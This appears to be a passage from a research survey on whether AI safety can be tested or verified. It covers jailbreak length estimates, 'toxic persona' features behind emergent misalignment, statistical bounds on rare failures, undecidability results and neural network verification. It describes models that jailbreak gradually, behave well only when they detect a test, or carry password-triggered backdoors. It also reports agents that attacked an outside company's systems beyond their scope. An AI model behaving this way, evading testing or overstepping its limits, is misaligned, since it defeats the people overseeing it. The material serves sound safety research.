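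In a second experiment, the chat model itself served as the whole mixture. Wolf and colleagues gave it texts written by a stand-in for the badly behaved component and classified 32 of the chat model's answers by hand after each sentence. After one sentence, all of the answers were still good. The estimated ratio log(1/α)/β implied that the model would start to misbehave after about three sentences, and it did so at roughly that point. A standard set of instructions delayed this by about one sentence. Across their experiments, they estimated that log(1/α) was between 18 and 30 (so α is between about 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁸) and β between 5 and 20.

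These estimates of α assume that the chat model contains a bad component, so they are not evidence that it does. Wolf and colleagues estimate α from the divergence between the stand-in and the chat model before either is given any input text. Any two different models have some divergence, so the method would produce a value for α even if the chat model contained no bad component.

The convergence of the chat model's behaviour on the stand-in's is better evidence, but it occurred in only one of the two experiments. In the first, the chat model kept resisting, which is why it could serve as the good component. The texts in the two experiments were formatted differently. If the chat model had been a mixture that included the first stand-in, with parameters in the range Wolf and colleagues report, it would have given way within a few sentences in that experiment too. So the mixture describes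 the model's response to one format but not the other.

They also ran the test on the version of Llama 2 without chat training. It shifted to bad behaviour sooner and more smoothly, but its estimated β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that human feedback makes bad behaviour both rarer and easier to distinguish from good behaviour. The two effects could cancel. If training cut α from e⁻⁵ to e⁻²⁵ and raised β from 1 to 5, the ratio log(1/α)/β would stay at five sentences.

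### Whether real models contain such characters

A third piece of evidence from Wolf and colleagues is that simple classifiers can use a model's internal state to tell desired from undesired statements about 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that undesired behaviour survives training, because a model that rejects bad statements must also be able to recognise them.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the updating rule itself in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They measured how Llama 3.1 8B's yes-or-no answers about itself change as its context fills with up to 128 answers typical of some persona, such as a narcissist. They fitted a formula in which the log odds of the persona start at a fixed value and rise with the number of examples raised to a power below one. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated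 at 0.98 with the model's behaviour, averaged over five personas, and two other models of similar size gave similar results. The curves had the same S-shape as the weights in the table above.

This supports the idea that models treat text as evidence about who is speaking. The power below one also suggests that Wolf's appendix, where evidence accumulates more slowly, is closer to reality than the main theorem. However, the formula fits averages over many questions, and the answers were single words from small models, so it may not hold for long free-form text.

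Bigelow and colleagues also studied activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Steering moved the log odds by a constant amount, whatever the context. Wolf and colleagues had recommended such methods because their theorem covers only models that nobody adjusts during use. But a constant shift in the log odds has the same effect as a smaller α, so it lengthens the text required without making the behaviour unreachable. This conclusion applies only to moderate steering, because the pattern broke down at large strengths. Filters outside the model also have limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, such as the existence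 of time-lock puzzles, which nobody can solve faster than a preset time.

Other groups have looked for the characters inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studies an effect that Betley and colleagues discovered, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, using a tool that splits activations into 2.1 million features. The feature that best controlled the effect was most active on text by morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

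A mixture would produce this effect. A bad author is more likely to write bad code, so training on bad code raises that author's weight, and the model picks up the author's other habits too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been behaving well. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for the features' origin and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits Wolf's account of where the bad component comes from.

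The theorem's mixture model fits less well in other respects. Wang and colleagues found ten features that control misalignment, several of them connected with sarcasm or fiction, and different training sets activated different combinations. The theorem allows any number of components as long as they fall into a good and a bad group, so it can accommodate many characters. Blended characters are harder to accommodate, because in a mixture one author writes the whole text, whereas features can be active together and to any degree. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a chatbot's default character as a position along one internal direction, and reports that the position can drift in some natural conversations without anyone trying to move it. Bayes' rule for two authors may not describe how a blended character responds to a text, so the formula for the required length may not apply.

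The misbehaviour that Wang and colleagues studied is also easy to suppress. Training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. A low score doesn't establish that the persona has gone, because in other experiments the toxic persona feature was more active even in models that scored 0%. One of these models had been trained on data of which only 5% was bad. Another had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and it had become more deceptive despite scoring 0% on the main misalignment test. Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch because they had first found it by studying models that misbehaved openly.

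## Testing for rare failures

A model that scores 0% for misalignment may still misbehave occasionally, because the score comes from a limited number of graded answers. The number of tests determines the upper limit testers can put on how often it misbehaves.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

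(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After n clean tests, a tester can therefore put the failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. For a rate of one in a million, that takes 2,995,731 clean tests. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 4.6 million.

This is also a lower bound on the number of tests any tester needs. Compare a perfect system with one that fails once in a million tests. If the tester runs fewer than about three million tests, the flawed system has more than a 5% chance of a clean record. So any rule that uses only passes and failures and always certifies the perfect system will also certify the flawed one more than 5% of the time. Nayebi's needle-in-a-haystack argument relies on the same fact about rare events.

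To pass reliably, a system has to fail much less often than the target rate. A system that just meets a target of one failure in a million has only a 5% chance of passing three million tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 58 million.

Showing that a system will fail on average less than once in N uses takes about 3N tests without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A thousand queries without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or three million failures per billion queries. That rate is acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for help with making a chemical weapon.

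### Life-critical software

Software engineers met this limit when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a program whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. A program that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Accumulating that many hours of testing takes 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

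Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). If a program has run for t hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is 1/2. An observer can start with stronger beliefs, but then the conclusion depends mostly on those beliefs. Someone who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed that before the test.

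Both papers considered ways around the problem, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In data that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six measurements. A line fitted to the logarithms of those rates predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. A fix can also introduce a new fault, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, so failure-free hours recorded before the fix count for less.

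The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every team. Testing can easily miss this dependence. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, joint failures are about 300 times as common as independence implies for three versions, yet a century of testing would probably not include one. Using several language models to check each other is likely to have a similar problem, since models trained on similar text probably share some mistakes.

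These arguments limit what engineers can demonstrate before a system goes into use, but they don't show that very reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches that reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but it took years of operation in many places to establish that record.

### What engineers did instead

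DO-178, the industry's guidance for certifying airliner software, did not rely on measured probabilities of software errors, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy figures. It prescribed good practice in development and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this approach still required a very low failure rate but accepted evidence that could not establish it.

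Guidelines from Britain's nuclear regulators did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. A plant that needed more safety than that had to get it from separate, redundant mechanisms. Engineers also tried to make systems easier to check by keeping designs simple, changing trusted designs in small steps and isolating the safety-critical functions. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that mathematical proof is practical only for systems designed with proof in mind. Britain's Ministry of Defence later asked contractors for a reasoned case that their particular system was reliable, without prescribing how to build it.

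Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still thought their basic message was valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now about the simulation and the software that judged the results. They were disappointed that the industry had collected little evidence of how well its recommended practices worked. The requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail less than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years before.

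The nuclear approach is probably the easiest to apply to language models, because developers can restrict what a model can do without understanding how it works. Simple design and small changes are much harder to apply, because a large model has billions of parameters and a new training run can change any of them.

### Three assumptions behind the count

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer writes 3,000 scenarios and runs each 1,000 times, that makes three million tests. But if the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, repeat runs add no information, so n is 3,000 and the bound is one in a thousand.

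Test inputs must also resemble the inputs in use. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing, so the bound becomes 3k/n. With k = 10, certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million takes thirty million tests. This helps with ordinary changes in what people ask, but someone who deliberately searches for a harmful prompt can make an input common in use that would almost never appear in testing. Then k has no useful limit, as in Wolf's mixture model.

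The third assumption is that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Aircraft software doesn't normally distinguish the two, but language models sometimes do. A 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but if it does, the bound no longer holds.

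If a model recognised a random 20.6% of tests and always behaved well on those, three million clean tests would count as about 2.4 million, and the bound would rise only from 1 to 1.26 in a million. But recognition is unlikely to be random. Tests for serious misbehaviour often present a tempting opportunity in an artificial setting, so the model may recognise exactly the tests that matter. In the extreme case, a model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it produces the same record as a well-behaved one, so the developer cannot tell them apart however many tests it runs.

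### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Pass-or-fail results leave out a lot of information, since a model that refuses a harmful request may have been very close to answering it. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities among m queries to the highest among n queries, where n is much larger than m.

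The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, the method assumes that for large n

−log Q(n) = C·n^(−c),

where C and c are constants that the ten highest values determine. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries start at an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third for each factor of ten.

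| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who had tested 1,000 queries, probably without seeing a single failure, would have good reason to worry about a million.

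Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, using requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single run of the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, including some with only 100 evaluation queries, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they usually overestimated the risk.

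Some forecasts were far off, though. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts 75% of the time.

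The experiments extrapolate by at most about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since that takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Butler and Finelli warned about this kind of step, because a statistical model that fits the testable range may fail beyond it. The method assumes that the worst failures belong to the same smooth tail as the near misses. If an AI model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain password, queries without the password provide no evidence of the problem. The experiments also use a fixed distribution of queries and leave out attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

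### Estimates from inside the model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, try to use access to the model itself to estimate tiny probabilities. They gave three small language models, with one, two and four layers, random text of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or Python code, and estimated how often each model would rank a given token as the most likely next one. The probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They approximated the true values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. By the 3/n bound, that many tests without a failure could only show that a probability was below about 1 in 22,000, so every target probability was too small for ordinary testing to confirm.

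Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output by oversampling the inputs that trigger it, then correcting for the oversampling. The tester draws inputs x from a distribution q that favours triggers, instead of the original distribution p, and gives each trigger found the weight p(x)/q(x). A trigger that is 1,000 times more common under q than under p therefore counts as a thousandth of a trigger. The estimate is correct on average, provided that q can produce every trigger.

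The second approach estimates the failure rate without finding a trigger. It records the model's activations just before the output on 65,536 runs, splits each run's activations into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This makes about 4.3 billion artificial samples, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. Combining the parts this way is valid only if they are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

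Wu and Hilton found that both approaches beat ordinary sampling and that importance sampling did better. They remain interested in the other approach because searching for inputs can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of the code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

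*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up, complicates the ranking. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, partly because their score was undefined for estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody would have those true values in practice. They devised a score that needs no such adjustment and ran the same benchmark. The search methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which is the most dangerous kind of error in a safety estimate. The method that recombines activations tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

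Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine steps of one in ten. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a higher threshold until the copies produce the token. On a score that treats over- and underestimates about equally, it beat all the earlier methods on the one- and four-layer models and tied with activation recombination on the two-layer model. On a score that penalizes underestimates heavily, activation recombination did better because its estimates are biased upward. The new method also made some large underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to the distribution they assume for the activations.

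All of this concerns single tokens from very small models. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that is closer to practice. It estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt by steering the model's activations towards harmful answers and then reweighting the results. It needs far fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it covers only one prompt at a time.

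Wu and Hilton suggest that such estimates could eventually help with models that behave well only when they detect a test. The tester would define a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability, then estimate the chance that an input drawn from it leads to a catastrophe. These probabilities would be extremely small. If each token is drawn uniformly at random from the 48,262 in their models' vocabulary, a particular sequence of five has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴, roughly fourteen orders of magnitude below that of the rarest event in the benchmark.

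## Deciding whether a program is safe

Testing shows only how a system behaves on the inputs tested. A verifier could instead read the program and prove that it is safe on every input, which is the aim of the *Guaranteed Safe AI* research programme. But a classic argument from computer science shows that no verifier can give a correct answer for every program.

### The halting argument

The argument builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, we could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses the algorithm to predict whether that program would stop if it read its own text. D runs forever if the algorithm predicts that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When D reads its own text, it does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the algorithm is wrong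 about D.

Now suppose somebody has a checker that reads any program and always answers correctly whether the program will ever do harm.

1. Take any program P.
2. Write a new program that simulates P, without letting P affect anything outside the simulation, and deletes the user's files if the simulation finishes.
3. The new program does harm if P stops, and never does harm if P runs forever.
4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore settles whether P stops. No algorithm can do that for every P, so the checker can't exist.

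Such programs are easy to write. For example, a program could check each even number above 2 and delete the user's files if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To know whether this program is harmful, we would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the argument to every non-trivial property of what a program computes (one that some programs have and others don't). It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than a thousand lines, which is easy to check.

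Several researchers have applied the argument to AI. Großmann cites Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) for the result that no algorithm can monitor every sufficiently expressive system as it runs and decide whether an action will cause harm. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves a version about corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. His agent takes one forbidden action if P stops and otherwise does nothing, so an algorithm that could decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility could also decide whether P stops. He has in mind agents that an attacker has modified, since nobody can assume much about their design.

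Simulating a harmful program for long enough will reveal the harm, but no amount of simulation will prove that a safe program is safe. Nayebi reverses this asymmetry when he places the problem in the standard hierarchy of undecidable problems. He proves a classification for the safe agents but then applies it to the unsafe ones.

He also argues that scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI work they could not check unaided, can't get around the theorem. In his corollary, the checker can consult the records that an oversight method produces. But he classifies the records of simple debate as ones an ordinary program can check, so consulting them gives the checker no new power. A checker that could somehow answer halting questions could determine whether any ordinary program is harmful. He avoids this outcome by giving the agents under inspection the same power. Real agents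 don't have it, so the corollary adds little to the original theorem.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and asks whether the two match in safety, meaning that either both are safe or both are unsafe. Under certain conditions, whether they match is a non-trivial property of what the first program computes, so Rice's theorem makes it undecidable. He concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will be safe, even given that the program is safe now, and that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety.

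This conclusion doesn't follow from his theorem, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and self-modification removes every answer except the one for input 0. The successor of a safe program is never safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about the successor of every safe program. The only difficulty in the example is telling which programs are safe to begin with.

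For some kinds of self-modification, knowing that a program is safe now doesn't help a checker predict whether its later versions will be safe. For example, a harmless program could store the text of another program P without running it, then replace itself with a program that simulates P and deletes the user's files if P stops. The first program is safe whatever P is, but deciding whether its successor is safe requires deciding whether P stops, which no algorithm can do for every P. Other kinds of self-modification are easy to check. A program that rewrites itself every morning to print a larger number never stops changing, but all its versions are clearly harmless.

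Gumbau Mezquita also argues that AI supervisors can't solve the problem. To audit a general system, he reasons, a supervisor must be just as general, so it needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A short, fixed program can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself, and it has no reason to modify itself. He accepts this when he discusses proof-carrying code, one of four containment methods for which he describes the price:

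| Method | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | A simple monitor, written in a restricted language, blocks actions it cannot approve | Actions that the language cannot describe |
| Proof-carrying code | The system attaches a proof of safety to each action, and a fast checker tests the proof | Safe actions whose proofs are too long, and time spent waiting |
| Bounded-horizon planning | The system plans only a fixed number of steps ahead | Awareness of long-term consequences |
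| Boxing | The system answers questions but has no access to networks or machinery | The ability to act |

All four prices are real, but engineers pay similar ones routinely.

### Choosing which programs to build

The main reply to the halting argument is that engineers choose which programs to build and run, so they don't need a method that works for every program. They can refuse to run the program that deletes files without settling Goldbach's conjecture. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be right about every program it approves. It could, for example, approve only programs that contain no instruction for changing files or running other code. It would answer "don't know" for many harmless programs, but it would never approve one that deletes a user's files.

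In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues argue for building only AI systems that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita describes their proposal as restricting AI to machines that halt over a finite domain, so that somebody could in principle check every case.

Both halves of this restriction, guaranteed halting and limited inputs, are necessary. For any program P, we can write another program that reads a number n, simulates P for n steps, and deletes the user's files if P has finished by then. This second program halts on every input, but it does harm on some input if and only if P halts, so no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it is safe on all inputs.

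Language models meet both conditions when they write a single answer, because they do a fixed amount of computation for each token and developers limit the length of prompts and answers. The halting argument therefore doesn't apply to one answer. It can apply to an agent that keeps working in a loop and runs its own code, unless the operator limits the number of steps.

For a system with such limits, the question is decidable in principle, but there are far too many cases to try them all. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, the size in Wu and Hilton's experiments, there are about 10⁴⁶⁸ different prompts of 100 tokens. Waiting for the program to finish may also take too long. A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so if nothing outside it intervenes, it must stop or start repeating itself within 2ⁿ steps, which is far too long to wait even when n is only a few hundred.

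Gumbau Mezquita objects that finite machines don't escape undecidability either. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every logical statement whether it is true in all finite structures. A checker could certify each fixed hardware configuration but not all of them at once. This matters only if the guarantee has to cover machines of every possible size, because the problem is decidable if there is a largest size, however big. Even when there is no largest size, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every statement. Mathematicians can still prove particular statements, such as that a given sorting program works on lists of every length.

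### Checking a limited number of steps

Nayebi doubts that people will restrict the kinds of agents they build, so he instead limits the number of steps to check. In Proposition 5, he claims that a randomised algorithm can quickly recognise agents that have zero probability of violating corrigibility within H steps, and can do so without revealing private information about them. H may grow only moderately with the size of the agent's description.

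The claim is almost certainly false as he states it. Suppose an agent receives a large logic puzzle, guesses an answer at random and does harm if the guess is right. Its probability of doing harm is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast test for zero probability of harm would therefore also quickly determine whether such puzzles have solutions. We could then solve every NP-complete problem quickly, which hardly any computer scientist believes is possible.

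The proof shows something much weaker. The verifier runs the agent many times in a simulator, adds random noise to each result to protect privacy, and averages the results to estimate the rate of harm. It answers "safe" if the estimate is below 1/4. With enough runs, an agent that does harm one time in ten will almost always pass. Lowering the threshold turns the method into ordinary statistical testing, to which the 3/n bound applies.

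An agent that waits until step H + 1 before doing harm also passes. Repeated checks can catch it only if each one starts from the agent's current state, including its memory. Nayebi suggests horizons of thousands of tokens, as in current adversarial tests. That is reasonable for a chatbot's answer but short for an agent that works for days.

### How hard finite networks are to verify

Many neural networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A typical verification problem is to determine whether any input in a given region produces an output that breaks a given condition. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

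The problem is hard because ReLUs can do logic. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − x is "not x", and ReLU(x + y − 1) is "x and y", since it is 1 only if both are 1. A network can combine these to compute any logical formula, and a few more units and conditions can force each input to be 0 or 1. Asking whether any input makes the output 1 is then the same as asking whether the formula has a solution, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

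The direct method checks each combination of active and inactive ReLUs separately, where a ReLU is active if its input is positive. Once we fix which ones are active, the whole network becomes linear, and fast methods exist for linear problems. But a network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ combinations, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains. Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, avoids most of this work. It temporarily ignores the ReLU conditions, solves the remaining linear problem, and returns to a ReLU only when the solution violates its condition.

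Reluplex verified various properties of a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, so each network has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Reluplex could nevertheless handle these networks, and its limit was about ten times the size that earlier tools could manage. An NP-complete problem can be infeasible in the worst case while many of its real instances are manageable.

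Reluplex is also a counterexample to one of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments. He claims that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour, so a system can always misbehave somewhere else. That is true of a verifier that only runs the system on chosen inputs. But Reluplex uses the network's weights, and a single linear problem it solves covers infinitely many inputs.

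Transformers can be much harder to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies an idealised kind with unique hard attention, in which each attention head looks only at the position with the highest score. The paper proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Accepting an input could stand for giving a forbidden output. Unlike the difficulty of NP-complete problems, this result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

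The proof resembles the halting argument, but with a limit on memory. A small transformer can read a long text made of numbered cells and check that each number is one more than the last, because each position only has to look back at the previous cell. With N-digit binary numbers, it can check a row of 2ᴺ cells. It can also compare each cell with the one above it by looking back to the most recent cell with the same number. If each row records a computer's memory at one step, the transformer can check a complete record of a computation that uses 2ᴺ memory cells. It accepts only a correct record of a computation that finishes, so finding out whether it accepts any text means finding out whether the computation finishes.

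These records can be enormous. In one family of examples, the shortest text that the nth transformer accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, although the transformers grow only moderately with n. At n = 10 that is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols, far more than any real model reads. If inputs are limited to a practical length, anyone can confirm a suspected violation by running the transformer once, so the problem drops back into NP, the class that contains the ReLU problem. The extra difficulty therefore comes almost entirely from inputs that can't occur in practice.

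Unique hard attention is also a simplification, since real transformers use soft attention, which spreads over many positions. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends it on the grounds that real transformers often concentrate on very few positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a proof by Sälzer and colleagues (2026) that verification is undecidable for some transformers with soft attention if their numerical precision is unlimited, though precision on real hardware is always limited.

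### *The Alignment Trap*

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that results of this sort make safe and highly capable AI impossible. One of the paper's five "pillars of impossibility" is that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, "even for non-zero error tolerances". Another is that the safe policies have measure zero, so a randomly chosen policy has zero probability of being safe.

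A coNP-complete problem is the complement of an NP-complete one, where the task is to confirm that no violation exists instead of finding one. Given the ReLU result, we would expect worst-case hardness under Yao's assumptions that safety must hold on every input and that the system can compute very flexible functions. Yao's summary goes further and claims that checking a powerful AI system could take longer than the age of the universe. That is possible for some systems, but the theorem doesn't identify them, and developers may be able to avoid building them.

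The phrase about error tolerances is misleading because the paper uses ε both for the share of inputs on which a policy is unsafe and for a distance. Yao calls a policy ε-robustly safe if, for every input x, it avoids catastrophe on every input closer to x than ε. Since x can be any input, the policy must avoid catastrophe everywhere, and the definition allows no error whatever the value of ε.

Under the other definition, allowing a small error rate makes certification much easier. By the 3/n bound, certifying the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that Yao considers necessary takes about three billion tests on realistic inputs, all without errors. This is a lot of testing, but the number of tests doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the system.

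The measure-zero claim holds if safety requires one exact value. For example, a random thermostat setting has no chance of being safe if only exactly 21 degrees is safe, but it may well be safe if any setting between 15 and 25 degrees is. Yao defines an output as safe if it causes no harm, and usually many outputs cause none.

A language model could always give its highest-scoring answer and refuse every prompt, with the refusal scoring comfortably higher than any alternative. Prompts have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and a small enough change to the weights leaves all the refusals in place. If refusing is harmless, the safe models fill a region of positive volume in weight space. Such a model is useless as a product, but the same reasoning applies to any useful model that is safe on every prompt by some margin. This argument doesn't show how large the region is or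 how to find it.

Yao's argument that the safe set has measure zero relies on safety rules that depend on facts the model cannot see. A system that has to answer will sometimes be wrong when the right answer depends on such a fact. This is a reason to let systems ask questions or decline to answer, but the calculation about volumes doesn't strengthen it. Allowing a small error also undermines the calculation. The thermostat that must be at exactly 21 degrees has a safe set of measure zero, but if it may be off by a tenth of a degree, the set has positive measure. Yao nevertheless claims that, under general conditions, impossibility results for perfect safety carry over to systems with a small permitted error.

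The theorems rest on what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. Yao argues that we use machine learning because nobody can list all the rules for a complex task, but that teaching a model a safety rule would take examples covering every case, and producing those would require such a list. The same argument would show that no model can learn to recognise cats. People can often judge a case correctly without being able to state the rule, and models can generalise from such judgements. The paradox does give a reason to doubt that examples alone can guarantee perfection, but few developers claim they can. Yao goes further and concludes that no system can be both AI and safety-critical, although the ACAS Xu networks are both.

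### What verifiers can handle in practice

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verification tools, held its fifth edition in 2024. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe substantial progress over the past decade on feed-forward networks, which have no attention, but consider transformers "largely out of reach". They suggest looking for subclasses of transformers that cannot encode large counters, because their hardness proof depends on such counters. They also show that the problem becomes somewhat easier if every attention head must choose the earliest of several equally good positions instead of the most recent.

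Each of the ACAS Xu networks has 300 ReLUs. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has about 4.7 million comparable units for each token it reads, or nearly five billion for a 1,000-token prompt. Better algorithms might make up for some of this difference, since the number of units doesn't determine how many cases a verifier has to consider.

Larger verifiers would still need a property to verify. The properties of ACAS Xu are conditions on a few numbers, such as that the network must not report a clear path when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. "Does no harm" is not a condition of this kind. Developers could train a second network to score text for harmfulness and then try to prove that the first never produces text with a high score. But the score is only a proxy for harm, so the first network could still produce harmful text that scores low. If the system acts in the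 world, a proof would also need a model of how the world responds.

For these reasons, proving things about the software around a model is often more practical. If a small program passes on an agent's requests to read files and blocks everything else, engineers can verify that program whatever the agent tries to do. This is the shielding in the table above. It protects only against the actions it covers, and it depends on the systems underneath having no weaknesses. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Großmann quotes one agent that described the attack as outside the intended scope and continued because its peers were doing the same.

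## Learning where some mistakes cannot be undone

Testing and verification are meant to establish that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. An agent in the open world will still meet untested situations, and it may have to learn from them as it goes. The theory of online learning studies agents that repeatedly see a situation, act, and use the result to act better next time. It measures their regret, the reward they miss compared with the best rule for acting. A typical theorem shows that regret per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

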